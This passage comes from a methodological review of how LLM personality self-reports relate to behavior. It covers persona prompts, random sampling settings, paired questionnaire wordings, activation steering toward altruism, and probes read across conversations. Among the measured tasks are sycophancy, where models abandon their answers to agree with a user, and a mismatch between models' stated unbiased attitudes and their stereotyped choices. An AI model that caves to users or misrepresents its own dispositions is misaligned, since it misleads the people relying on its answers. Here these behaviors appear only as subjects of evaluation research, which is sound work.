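To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make the target less obvious. For example, they replaced "Is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. Across the eight models, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in answers to the original Big Five questionnaire and 24% after the rewrite. For the values questionnaire, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, but this drop was less certain (p = .078). The experiment didn't use personas, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

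The behavioral measure may also be too weak to detect a real effect of personas. It uses fixed responses rather than text the models wrote, and the responses are only loosely linked to values. Even when people rated the responses, the value assigned to a response explained only about 8% of the variance in average ratings, compared with 2% by chance. However, when Song and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the values shifted in a similar pattern across pairs (average cosine .78). The measure can therefore detect a consistent change, so noise alone is a less likely explanation for the lack of a human-like pattern under personas.

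These results don't contradict the ones from social media posts. A model told to act as an 80-year-old has to infer the relevant values, while a model told to be extremely talkative is given the trait directly. Song and colleagues also measured which of several reasonable responses a model favored, and a persona can affect that choice less than it can affect a post written in character.

### When simulated people are the right subjects

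The best defense of persona studies is that many people want to know about the personas themselves. A company may use a model to play difficult customers, or a game studio may need a character who stays timid for a whole scene. They care about the character's traits as the model plays them, so a prompt that changes those traits is working as intended. Serapio-García and colleagues describe their aim partly as testing how well models emulate human traits. For that purpose, different personas in one model are better subjects than 25 models without personas.

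On this view, researchers no longer need to remove the effect of instruction-following, even though it shapes both the questionnaire score and the performance. If a persona described as timid scores low on boldness and also hesitates in the scene, the score has correctly predicted the performance. Someone given a long character description without trait words could use a short questionnaire to predict how the model will play the character.

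The defense still requires a behavioral measure that doesn't just repeat the prompt. A character who keeps saying he is timid while making bold decisions would pass a test based on word choice. The personas in the study also need to resemble the ones people will use. A correlation across characters from extremely low to extremely high boldness is little evidence that a questionnaire can distinguish two moderately timid customers. The results from Song and colleagues are a warning for anyone who simulates demographic groups, because a model that answers questionnaires like a group may not favor the responses the group's members would.

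The defense also doesn't extend to the model without a persona. Its ordinary assistant character is at most one more data point alongside the 1,250 respondents or 406 characters, and a strong correlation across the others doesn't show that its self-report is accurate. Llama 3.3 could describe and play Tony Soprano consistently and still be wrong about how often it gives unwanted advice without a persona. To find out how much of the agreement depends on the personas, researchers need to take the same measures from the same models both with the personas and with only random changes of settings, as Kocielnik and colleagues did with 30 persona descriptions.

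## Random settings against personas in eleven models

Kocielnik and colleagues compared personas with random changes to settings in eleven models, using the same questionnaires and tasks for both. Several of these researchers had also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, which found that self-reports hardly predicted behavior. Its main test varied only the settings, which probably explains part of that result.

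### What a temperature and a seed can change

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models under all 27 combinations of three system prompts, three temperatures and three seeds. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before a conversation. The three used were an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and the seed determines the random numbers. Under each setting, the models answered questionnaires about the Big Five traits and self-regulation. In separate conversations, they did tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two kinds of honesty.

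For each model, the researchers regressed the task scores on the traits and counted how often a slope had the sign expected from research on people. Depending on the trait, 45% to 62% of the signs matched, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and only 52% of those had the expected sign. One model, Qwen 235B, did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

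Settings like these probably produce close to zero trait variance for a self-report to measure. A particular seed doesn't make a model bolder. When the model moves from a questionnaire to a card game, the same seed feeds random numbers into a different text, so there is no reason to expect a high extraversion score to go with more risk-taking in the game. Raising the temperature mainly makes the answers more varied. A system prompt could change a model's character consistently, but these three all leave it close to the ordinary assistant. Instruction training seems to reduce trait variance further, since Han and colleagues found that it made self-reports significantly less variable on five of the six traits.

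Self-reports can vary a lot even when the trait doesn't. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, asked models the same questions in 250 different orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

In the eleven-model study, little of the variation in Big Five scores came from the settings. Kocielnik and colleagues compared scores from two conversations under the same setting, and across settings the two sets correlated between .01 (for openness) and .10 (for neuroticism). If these correlations are treated as reliabilities, the scores could correlate with a perfectly measured behavior in another conversation at most √.01 = .10 for openness and √.10 = .32 for neuroticism. A study that relies on differences between settings would therefore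 find little agreement even if both instruments were excellent.

### The same measures under two sources of variation

The eleven models included two Claude models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Mistral. Each model did four tasks.

| Task | What the model does | The two policies in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many cards to turn over, up to 32, in each of 20 rounds, where a loss card wipes out the round's gains | Loss-averse; gain-seeking |
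| Sycophancy | Answers 52 moral dilemmas, then answers again after the user gives the opposite answer | Independent judgment; deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answers 30 knowledge questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again after seeing its answer | Calibrated confidence; keeping confidence stable |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Unbiased categorization; fast, intuitive categorization |

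The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory of how intentions lead to actions. The second questionnaire's items are about a specific behavior rather than general character. They cover the respondent's attitude to the behavior, whether others expect it, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether the respondent intends to do it. In people, such intentions correlate about .47 with behavior, while broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with any particular behavior.

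Every questionnaire item about a task came in two versions, one for each policy. For example, a model rated "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" from 1 to 7, and in another run it rated the same sentence about a gain-seeking strategy. Kocielnik and colleagues used a grid of 27 settings like the earlier one and ran each setting with both versions, which made 54 conditions per model. They also used 30 short persona descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians, with the temperature and seed fixed. Each persona was also run with both versions, which made 60 conditions per model.

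They ran everything twice, once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once in separate ones. The table shows the average within-model correlation between self-report and behavior.

| Task and self-report scale | Same conversation, settings | Same conversation, personas | Separate conversations, settings | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking, intention | .22 | .13 | .12 | .10 |
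| Sycophancy, intention | .47 | .41 | −.07 | .09 |
| Honesty, attitude | .67 | .53 | .53 | .38 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −.59 | −.64 | −.66 | −.63 |

With the Big Five questionnaire, no task's correlation exceeded .07 under the settings grid, even in a shared conversation.

### How a shared conversation creates agreement

In a shared conversation, the model still has the questionnaire and its own ratings in its context when it starts the task, and that text can directly affect its behavior. After a questionnaire about independent judgment, the models changed essentially none of their answers to agree with the user. They changed 43% after a questionnaire about deferring and 55% with no questionnaire.

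The policy named in the questionnaire therefore affects both scores. It changes the self-report because a model may endorse independence more strongly than deference, and it changes the behavior because the model tends to act on the policy it has just read about. The two scores can then agree even if the model has no stable tendency to defer or resist. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire to another conversation, the sycophancy correlation fell from .47 to −.07. Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 went from hardly ever deferring to deferring most of the time.

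A shared conversation creates a correlation only if its content differs between data points. The Big Five questionnaire, for example, contains the same 44 statements in every condition. With it in the conversation, the models turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9 and deferred to the user 17% of the time instead of 55%. Because this shift was common to all conditions, it could change the averages without producing a correlation.

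This also complicates the comparison between the two questionnaires. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that questions about a specific behavior predict it better than broad traits do. They acknowledge that the designs are asymmetric, and argue that naming the behavior is what they wanted to test. But the specific questionnaire was also the only one with two opposed versions. A fairer test would use one version of each item and check whether intention still predicted behavior across settings.

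A shared conversation doesn't always raise agreement. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average correlation across tasks was .38 when the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation and .66 when they were in separate ones. The text of the questionnaire may have changed the model's answers and its behavior by different amounts or in different directions.

It isn't clear whether the models responded to the questionnaire's wording or to their own ratings. Researchers could test this by editing the transcript before the task begins, such as by changing a model's rating from 6 to 2. If the model's behavior followed the edited rating, it would be acting on the transcript, and the original agreement between ratings and behavior could have arisen without any tendency that existed before the conversation.

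### What the paired wordings do to the correlation

Pairing the wordings can produce a high correlation even if settings and personas have no effect. Suppose the 54 points form two equal groups, one for each wording, and that self-report and behavior are unrelated within each group. Let d be the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within a group, with one value for the self-report (d₁) and one for the behavior (d₂). Then

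r = d₁d₂ / √((d₁² + 4)(d₂² + 4))

If both gaps are two standard deviations, r is .50, and it rises to .80 if both are four. On a scatterplot the points form two clouds, and the correlation comes entirely from the difference between the clouds' means.

The study's scatterplots look like this for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Only in the card game did the two scores also rise together within each cloud. Kocielnik and colleagues point this out and ran a check. For each setting, they subtracted the self-report under one wording from the self-report under the other, did the same with the raw behavior, and correlated the differences. In the card game the correlation rose from .22 to .46, so larger changes in stated intention went with larger changes in the number of cards. For sycophancy it fell from .47 to −.02, and for implicit bias it changed from −.59 to .16. (The check doesn't work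 for honesty, because calibrated confidence and stable confidence aren't opposites.)

Separate conversations keep the questionnaire out of the model's context during the task, but its wording still affects how the researchers score the behavior. They scored each behavior from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the policy in the matching questionnaire, although the task itself no longer mentioned a policy. In the persona data for the card game, each model had 60 self-reports but only 30 behavior scores, so each behavior apparently entered the correlation twice, scored in opposite directions.

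A model that changes 80% of its answers to agree with the user, whatever the setting, might rate its intention to be independent at 6 and its intention to defer at 3. Its behavior would score .2 for independence and .8 for deference, so r would be −1. If the model changed 20% of its answers instead, the scores would be .8 and .2, and r would be +1. The settings don't matter in either case. The sign of r shows whether the model gives its higher rating to the policy that its behavior fits better.

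The published results support this reading. If each behavior score y enters once as y and once as 1 − y, every model averages .5, so the models no longer differ. For the three tasks with opposed policies, the between-model slopes in separate conversations are 0.00 under both settings and personas.

This gives a simpler explanation of the negative correlation for implicit bias. The models gave strongly stereotyped answers in nearly every condition, so if they also endorsed unbiased categorization more than intuitive categorization, the scoring alone would make r negative. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compare the correlation to *compensatory effort* in people, where someone who tries hard to suppress a bias ends up showing more of it. An auditor would want to know about the mismatch between the models' stated attitudes and their behavior, but it doesn't show that a model becomes more biased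 when its stated intention to be fair increases. The check on differences gave a weak result in the other direction.

The honesty correlation of .53 is harder to interpret. It persisted when the measures were taken in separate conversations, so a shared transcript can't fully explain it. The correlation may arise because some models favor calibrated over stable confidence in their self-reports and also behave more in line with it. That would be a kind of agreement between self-report and behavior, but it amounts to one comparison per model, even though the calculation uses 54 points.

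### Steadier self-reports under personas

Personas did make the self-reports more repeatable. For each of the 44 combinations of model and task, Kocielnik and colleagues compared self-reports from two conversations under the same setting or persona. In 75% of the combinations, the scores agreed more closely under personas than under settings. For stated intentions, the average correlation between conversations was .53 under settings and .67 under personas.

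Even .53 is much higher than the Big Five figures under the same settings, which were at most .10. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to the system prompts, but the paired wordings are another likely reason. A model that endorses independence more than deference in both conversations will produce a high correlation even if no setting has any effect.

The more repeatable self-reports did not restore agreement with behavior. Every model that lacked a positive correlation across separate conversations under settings also lacked one under personas. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B showed clear positive agreement under settings, and it weakened in both under personas (from .65 to .40 and from .66 to .50, respectively). Agreement on sycophancy rose slightly, from −.07 to .09, but the interval for the change included zero when the researchers resampled whole models.

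This is a weaker test of personas than it may seem. The researchers chose the 30 descriptions from a pool of 500 for sharing the fewest words, so they varied greatly in vocabulary but not necessarily in sycophancy or appetite for risk. A description of a discus thrower, for example, doesn't indicate whether he gives in during an argument. On the questionnaire about specific behaviors, personas increased the spread of scores by only 12% to 27%, depending on the scale, and none of the increases was significant. The difference between the two wordings could easily hide any agreement the personas added. Personas that describe the relevant trait, like the adjective prompts used by Serapio-García and colleagues, would produce more variation but would also affect both measures directly.

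Personas also raised *internal consistency*, which is high when the items on a scale rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. Averaged over the models, alpha for the Big Five scales ranged from .24 to .72 under settings and from .79 to .86 under personas, close to the values for people. Kocielnik and colleagues take this as evidence that noise in the questionnaire doesn't explain why the Big Five failed to predict behavior.

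High alpha doesn't rule that out. Conscientiousness had an alpha of .82 under personas, but scores from two conversations with the same persona correlated only .06. The model answered all 44 items in one response, so an early rating could influence later ones. A model that happened to rate itself as careful at first might keep doing so for the rest of the scale, then rate itself as careless in the next conversation.

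A small calculation shows how the two numbers can fit together. Suppose each of nine items reflects the persona with variance 0.07, a shift shared by all items in one conversation with variance 0.93, and separate error with variance 2. Then

alpha = 1 / (1 + 2/9) = .82

correlation between conversations = 0.07 / (1 + 2/9) = .06

The shift moves all nine items together, so it raises alpha as if it were part of what the scale measures. It doesn't carry over to a behavioral test in another conversation, so it can't help predict the result of that test. The Big Five results that Kocielnik and colleagues report for separate conversations with personas all involve neuroticism, conscientiousness or agreeableness. Scores on these scales correlated at most .17 between conversations, so they were still too unstable for a fair test.

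The stability of openness did rise, from .01 to a fairly high .61. But even perfect stability would show only that a persona leads a model to describe itself the same way each time. A model told that it is a zoologist could call itself curious in every conversation without asking any more questions than usual.

### Pooling one correlation per model

Each figure in the results table is an average of up to eleven correlations, one per model. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated self-report with behavior across each model's 54 or 60 conditions. They then converted the correlations with Fisher's z, averaged them, and converted the average back. They weighted each correlation by n − 3, where n is the model's number of conditions, so models with equal numbers of conditions count equally.

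Pooling in this way keeps differences between models from creating the correlation, as they could if all 594 points went into one ordinary correlation.

The average can hide large differences between models. For intention and sycophancy in a shared conversation, the correlation was .95 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published interval around the average of .47 is narrow, from .39 to .53, because the formula uses the total number of conditions and assumes that every model has the same underlying correlation. Counting each of the ten models with data as one observation, the published correlations give an interval of about −.02 to .77, which is the relevant one for models outside the study.

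Fisher's z also gives extra weight to very strong correlations. Two models with correlations of .97 and 0 have a pooled correlation of .78, although their ordinary average is .49. This affects the honesty result in separate conversations under settings. The pooled correlation there is .53, but three models had correlations between .86 and .97 and seven had correlations of .15 or less, so it describes neither group well.

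Personas lowered the three strong correlations to between .64 and .79 and hardly changed the others, which reduced the pooled figure to .38. In a regression across the models, the average slope hardly changed (−.01, p = .86). So personas weakened agreement in the models that had it, but it would be misleading to say this of models generally.

The paired wordings also affect how the regression's within-model and between-model slopes can be interpreted. For sycophancy in a shared conversation, the within-model slope of .53 is evidence that these models resist the user more after endorsing independent judgment than after rating a policy of deferring. But the conditions differ mainly in the policy being rated, so the slope provides little evidence about whether the settings change both measures.

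The between-model slopes are little help in choosing a model, because a model's average self-report combines its ratings of two opposed policies, so a model that agrees with everything gets a high score. Its average behavior score measures how closely it followed whichever policy the questionnaire had named. The positive slope for the card game, .24, therefore suggests that models that endorse both policies more also follow both more closely. It doesn't show that models that rate themselves as cautious turn over fewer cards.

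To test that, a researcher would subtract each model's rating of the gain-seeking policy from its rating of the loss-averse one and correlate the difference with the model's average number of cards in a separate conversation. The Big Five analysis comes closer to this test because it uses the raw behavior and no opposed policies. Only one of its eight between-model slopes in a shared conversation was significant, besides the link between neuroticism and caution in the card game. Models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what Kocielnik and colleagues expected from research on people.

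## Steering one model toward altruism

Activation steering does not change the prompt, so a trait word in the prompt cannot make two measures shift together. Sun and Zhang varied Qwen 2.5-7B by prompting and then by steering, and scored its answers in the same six economic games each time.

Sun and Zhang built the altruism direction from moral dilemmas rather than from the games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers, and Qwen answered each one under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the self-interested one scored below 50. The direction is the average difference between the paired answers' activations at layer 20 of 28.

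The Ultimatum Game is a Dictator Game in which the other player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the Trust Game, the model sends money that is tripled, and it may get some back. In the Apology Game, it has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to repay. The other two games are a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about overfishing a shared lake. Sun and Zhang took three measures from each answer, none of them a self-report: GPT-4.1-mini's rating, the projection of the activations onto the altruism direction, and the choice itself.

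### Eleven prompts, roughly two groups

To produce variation through prompts, Sun and Zhang sampled answers under five altruistic instructions, five self-interested ones, and no instruction. The altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projections, and the model gave more in the Dictator Game.

This agreement has the same weakness as agreement across personas, and the direction comes from answers to the same kind of instructions. GPT-4.1-mini also helped select the answers used to derive the direction before rating the games, so the direction partly reflects how that model scores altruism. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that using one model as the judge throughout may be circular.

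Ratings and projections were also about the same with self-interested instructions as with no instructions. The eleven conditions therefore form roughly two groups, five altruistic and six not, and a correlation across them would mostly reflect the gap between the groups. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may already be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not be the opposite end of the altruism direction. In either case, the data provide little evidence on whether the measures can distinguish a fairly selfish condition from a very selfish one.

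### Ratings and choices under steering

Steering toward altruism raised the model's average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 without steering to $55 at strength 3. These amounts are stronger evidence than the ratings because the judge only had to find the dollar amount in each answer.

Steering also changed the model's wording. The word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at strength 3. A count of "kind" would therefore correlate with the gifts across these strengths, and so would anything else that changes steadily as the strength increases. The eleven data points differ only in how strongly one model was steered, so a high correlation across them may show only that both measures increase with strength.

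A correlation also ignores how much each measure changes. In the Apology Game, ratings tripled between strengths 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only half. Suppose the ratings at five strengths were 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the offers were $40, $45, $50, $55 and $60. The correlation would be 1, even though the judge would report far more improvement than the other player received. Researchers need to report the slopes as well. (Strength 5 is also outside the range of −3 to 3 that Sun and Zhang mostly relied on, because the text became less coherent beyond it. Damaged text may explain some of the gap.)

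The results for forgiveness are more worrying because those experiments stayed within that range. Sun and Zhang built a second direction, for forgiveness, in the same way and tested it in situations where another player had usually done something wrong. Steering toward forgiveness raised the ratings, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In the Trust Game, for example, the model wrote about cautiously rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30.

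A small payment could be a sensible way to forgive someone who kept everything last time, so the problem may be in how that game was scored. That explanation is less plausible for the costly punishment game, where the other player had taken an extra $15 and the model could pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Choices in this game also became less forgiving as the ratings rose. A validity correlation across the steering strengths would be negative in this game, but a researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that the steering worked.

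### Agreement by arithmetic

The projection needs special care under steering. With v as the direction and β as the strength, the steered activation's projection onto v is

(a + βv) · v = a · v + β‖v‖²

Adding βv to a layer's activations raises a probe's reading along v at that layer by β‖v‖², whatever the model writes. The reading therefore agrees with the steering strength by arithmetic. Sun and Zhang's published steering results avoid this problem because they rely on ratings and choices.

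The formula also gives the strengths a natural scale. Because v is the average altruistic activation minus the average self-interested one, ‖v‖² equals the gap between the projections of those two averages. Steering at strength 1 moves the projection by the gap that the instructions produced in the dilemmas, and strength 3 by three times that gap.

Suppose the projections of unsteered answers have a standard deviation of half the gap. Across the seven whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, the strength has a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between projection and strength is then

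2 / √(2² + 0.5²) = .97

even if steering doesn't change a single word. If gifts correlate .60 with strength, and strength is the only link between the two measures, the projection and the gifts will correlate .97 × .60 = .58. That number describes how gifts respond to steering. It contains no evidence that the projection measures altruism, since the same arithmetic holds for a random direction.

An obvious remedy is to train a separate probe, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give a good reason to do so in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, allowing each direction the same amount of disturbance to unrelated text. The direction that best detected a concept was generally not the one that best changed it. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between the groups' average activations,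 while detection worked better after adjusting for how much activations varied within each group. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

But steering still raises the reading of a separately trained probe as a matter of arithmetic if the probe reads the steered layer. Let w be any linear probe that scores the altruistic training answers higher on average than the self-interested ones. Steering at strength β raises its reading by β(w · v), where w · v is the difference between its average scores for the two sets. At strength 1, the reading therefore rises by that full difference, however the researcher trained the probe.

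A probe at a later layer is better, because it reads activations that the model has processed further. But the added vector still travels forward through the network's skip connections, so the activations may no longer resemble those the probe was trained on. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, trained probes for 67 behaviors on unsteered text and read them four to five layers after the steering. For each steered behavior, they compared changes in the probes' readings for the other behaviors with changes in a judge's scores for them. The average rank correlation was between .33 and .45 in each of the three models, though .83 or more was possible given the noise in the judge's scores. Readouts fitted to the measured effects of steering reached .65 to .70, so probes trained on ordinary text seem to be poor at reading steered activations.

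The cleanest method is to save the generated text and run it through the model again without steering, so that the projection can change only because the words changed. (If the researcher steers a single layer and reads at that layer, subtracting β‖v‖² from the steered reading gives the same result.) The drawback is that the probe then scores the text, much as a judge does, and no longer measures the state that the steering created.

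Researchers can also steer along one direction and measure along another, for instance by steering toward altruism and measuring forgiveness. The measurement still shifts by β times the dot product of the two directions, unless they are perpendicular or the researcher removes the overlap.

### How strong to steer

Even with independent measures, the correlation depends on which steering strengths the researcher chose. Suppose each unit of strength raises both a rating and a gift by one unit, and each answer's rating and gift have independent errors, each with variance 4. With equal numbers of answers at each strength, the correlation is r = V / (V + 4), where V is the variance of the strengths.

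| Strengths used | Variance of the strengths | r, single answers | r, averages of 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | .14 | .81 |
| −3, 0, 3 | 6 | .60 | .97 |
| −5, 0, 5 | 16.67 | .81 | .99 |

The same model, direction and instruments can therefore give almost any positive correlation.

Real models respond to steering less linearly than this. In Sun and Zhang's Dictator and Ultimatum Games, steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish down to strength −2, but stronger negative steering made it offer more. A correlation computed over strengths from 0 to 3 would therefore differ from one computed over −5 to 5. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and found that trait scores typically rose at low strengths and then fell. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

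Damaged text can be a shared cause. Imagine a direction that affects neither altruism nor generosity, tested equally often at −5, −3, 0, 3 and 5. At −5 and 5 the text falls apart, which lowers the altruism rating by 30 points and the gift by $20. If both measures otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 10, then

covariance = 0.4 × 0.6 × 30 × 20 = 144

r = 144 / √(316 × 196) = .58

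where 316 and 196 are the variances of the rating and the gift. Without the two extreme strengths, r is zero. A plot against strength would reveal the problem, because both measures would fall at both ends.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which accuracy and coherence fell together. The study compared prompting with a commercial steering tool on 171 exam questions. For the smaller of two Llama models, accuracy was 66% with prompting and 46% with steering, and coherence was 4.6 and 2.2 on a five-point scale. Across all responses, coherence and accuracy correlated .30. Damage from steering can also make measures disagree. Under strong steering, Sun and Zhang's model gave reasons that didn't match its final choice.

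Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that at very high steering strengths a transformer's next-word probabilities converge to values that depend on the steering direction and not on the prompt. A model steered that strongly would give much the same reply to a questionnaire as to a game. They recommend finding the largest strength before the output degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that expresses the concept most without lowering quality beyond a set limit.

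The upper limit on steering strength is useful for validity studies, but choosing the strength with the largest effect favors a high correlation. It would be better to fix several strengths in advance across the safe range. For each behavior, Ong and colleagues used the widest range in which no sampled answer was too repetitive or more than 20% harder for the unsteered model to predict. Researchers could also choose strengths that match the spread of projections under ordinary prompts, which would make the correlation more relevant to unsteered answers.

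### Testing whether the direction matters

Steering can test whether adding a direction changes a model's choices, which natural variation cannot do. When an altruistic prompt raises both a projection and a gift, it may affect them separately, and the direction may play no part in the choice. When a researcher sets the steering strength and keeps the prompt fixed, a change in gifts must be an effect of the intervention. Sun and Zhang's $40 increase is therefore evidence that adding the direction changes what the model does, whatever the correlation between their measures.

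A direction can predict a model's behavior without affecting it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer. In one small Qwen model, the direction predicted this significantly better than chance, but removing it from the activations didn't change the model's behavior at all. Removing a more accurate direction from another model reduced the rate at which it abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large effects on later computation. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones but were slightly less accurate, with a median of 90.4% compared with 93.8%. Much of what a probe learns can help it detect a concept without giving it any control over the output.

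In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play the Dictator Game under a generous prompt and a selfish one, and identified internal features that differed between the two. In one test, they ran the generous prompt with some features set to their values from the selfish prompt, so they didn't have to choose a steering strength. Changing 328 features that were relatively active in multistep reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing 328 features drawn at random from those not linked to either kind of task they had tested reduced it by 0.6 points. Because each value came from a real run, this test is less likely than strong steering to push the model far outside its usual range.

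These experiments show that changing the activations is enough to change behavior, but not that the direction explains why one unsteered answer, or one model, is more generous than another. A probe could fail to detect natural differences in altruism even if adding its direction makes the model give away more money.

### How much else changes

A causal effect also isn't necessarily specific to altruism. Zhang and colleagues combined their features into a steering direction and used it in other games without a generous or selfish prompt. In the Trust Game, the share invested rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. Steering had a negligible effect on three reasoning questions with numerical answers, so it didn't just make the model write bigger numbers.

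That discriminant check is useful but easy to pass, because a direction for general warmth, or for trust in other people, could also raise investments without affecting arithmetic. Sun and Zhang came closer to a hard test by building a direction for expecting altruism from others. This direction changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the altruism direction did, which suggests that the two directions are partly distinct.

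The results from Ong and colleagues give reason to expect more overlap than such checks reveal. In Qwen 2.5-7B, half of the tested pairs of behaviors showed a significant side effect, or roughly 33 side effects for each steered behavior. Steering in random directions had almost no effect, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain these side effects. Across their three models, a single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the effects. It ran from short, minimal answers to ones with more initiative, examples and explanation. If steering toward altruism also makes answers more elaborate, a judge may reward the elaboration by giving higher ratings on several supposedly different traits at once.

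The side effects also depended on which behavior the researchers steered. Among pairs of behaviors where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In one Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The same two measures would therefore correlate positively across steering strengths in one experiment and negatively in the other. Researchers who use steering to estimate discriminant correlations should report which trait they steered, and ideally give results from steering each trait in turn.

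Steering also produces much more variation in some traits than in others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered two models toward 53 traits. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already strong without steering, and the strongest steering raised them by only 2 to 4 points out of 100 on average. General traits such as sarcasm and sycophancy rose by an average of 21 points in one of the models. Measures of resourcefulness would therefore probably have lower validity correlations than measures of sarcasm.

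Some traits are also harder to steer in one direction than the other. *PERSONA* (2026) found that a self-interest direction had little effect even at high strengths, and attributed this to safety training. Sun and Zhang likewise found it much easier to make Qwen generous than selfish, but Qwen gave only $15 without steering, so its giving had little room to fall. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues studied gave 46% of its money without steering, and negative steering moved it toward giving nothing. A researcher who steers only toward altruism would see far more variation in Qwen than in Llama.

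## Self-ratings and probes across ordinary conversations

Steering can push a model far outside the range it covers in normal use, so we can't infer from a strong effect under steering how well two measures agree without it. Martorell and Bianchi tested the same eight models with and without steering. In the comparison without steering, each subject was one turn of a conversation, and the subjects differed only because the conversations did.

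The eight models were three from Meta's Llama family, four from Google's Gemma 3 family, and Qwen 2.5 7B, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each of them. Sixty of the topics were everyday, such as a balcony herb garden. Martorell and Bianchi chose the other 40, such as a trip to see an eclipse and a data-entry backlog, to bring out particular states and so widen the range.

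### Four states and three places to read them

The study covered happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. Martorell and Bianchi built the probes for the last three the same way as the happiness probe, with system prompts that told the model to be interested or bored, focused or distracted, and impulsive or planning-oriented. The prompts were blunt. The happy one told the model it was "really, profoundly happy" and asked for friendly, encouraging phrasing. For each probe, they used the layer that best separated 40 new texts, each written to express one pole or the other.

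After every reply, the model rated one state from 0 to 9. The question and answer were added only to a copy of the conversation and then discarded, so no rating could influence a later turn. The probability-weighted average of the ten digits was more informative than the single most likely digit, which hardly varied from turn to turn.

They read each probe at several points, of which three matter most:

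- Before the question, averaged over the whole of the model's previous reply. This is the state that the rating should report.
- After the question, at the point where the model is about to output the digit.
- At the start of the next ordinary reply, after the user's real next message. This reading comes from the same position in a message as the one after the question, but without the question.

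### Taking out the drift

Ratings and probe scores both drifted over the ten turns. Average ratings rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. Probe scores rose only for impulsivity, and fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations for the other three. To separate this drift from moment-to-moment agreement, Martorell and Bianchi fitted a model of the form

rating = baseline + β₁ log(turn) + β₂ (probe score) + conversation effects + topic effect + error

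The baseline and both slopes can differ between the eight models. The conversation effects give each conversation its own level and drift, since its ten turns are not independent. β₁ is the average drift, and β₂ shows whether the rating is higher than expected for that turn when the probe score is higher. Because both scores are in standard deviations, β₂ can be interpreted much like a correlation.

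Adjusting for turn changes the results. Without the turn term, 7 of the 32 combinations of model and state had a significantly positive association and 11 had a significantly negative one. For happiness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, adding the term changed the association from significantly negative to significantly positive.

### Agreement before and after the question

Even with the drift removed, ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading before the question. The table gives β₂, averaged over the eight models.

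| State | Before the question | After the question | Start of the next ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | .11 | .33 | .04 |
| Interest | .02 | .27 | −.02 |
| Focus | .03 | .09 | .03 |
| Impulsivity | .03 | .09 | .01 |

Before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 of the 32 combinations, where the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings. After the question, it was positive and significant in 19, where the probe explained an average of 13.6%. Averaging only over significant results inflates both figures, which are 1.0% and 8.4% over all 32 combinations.

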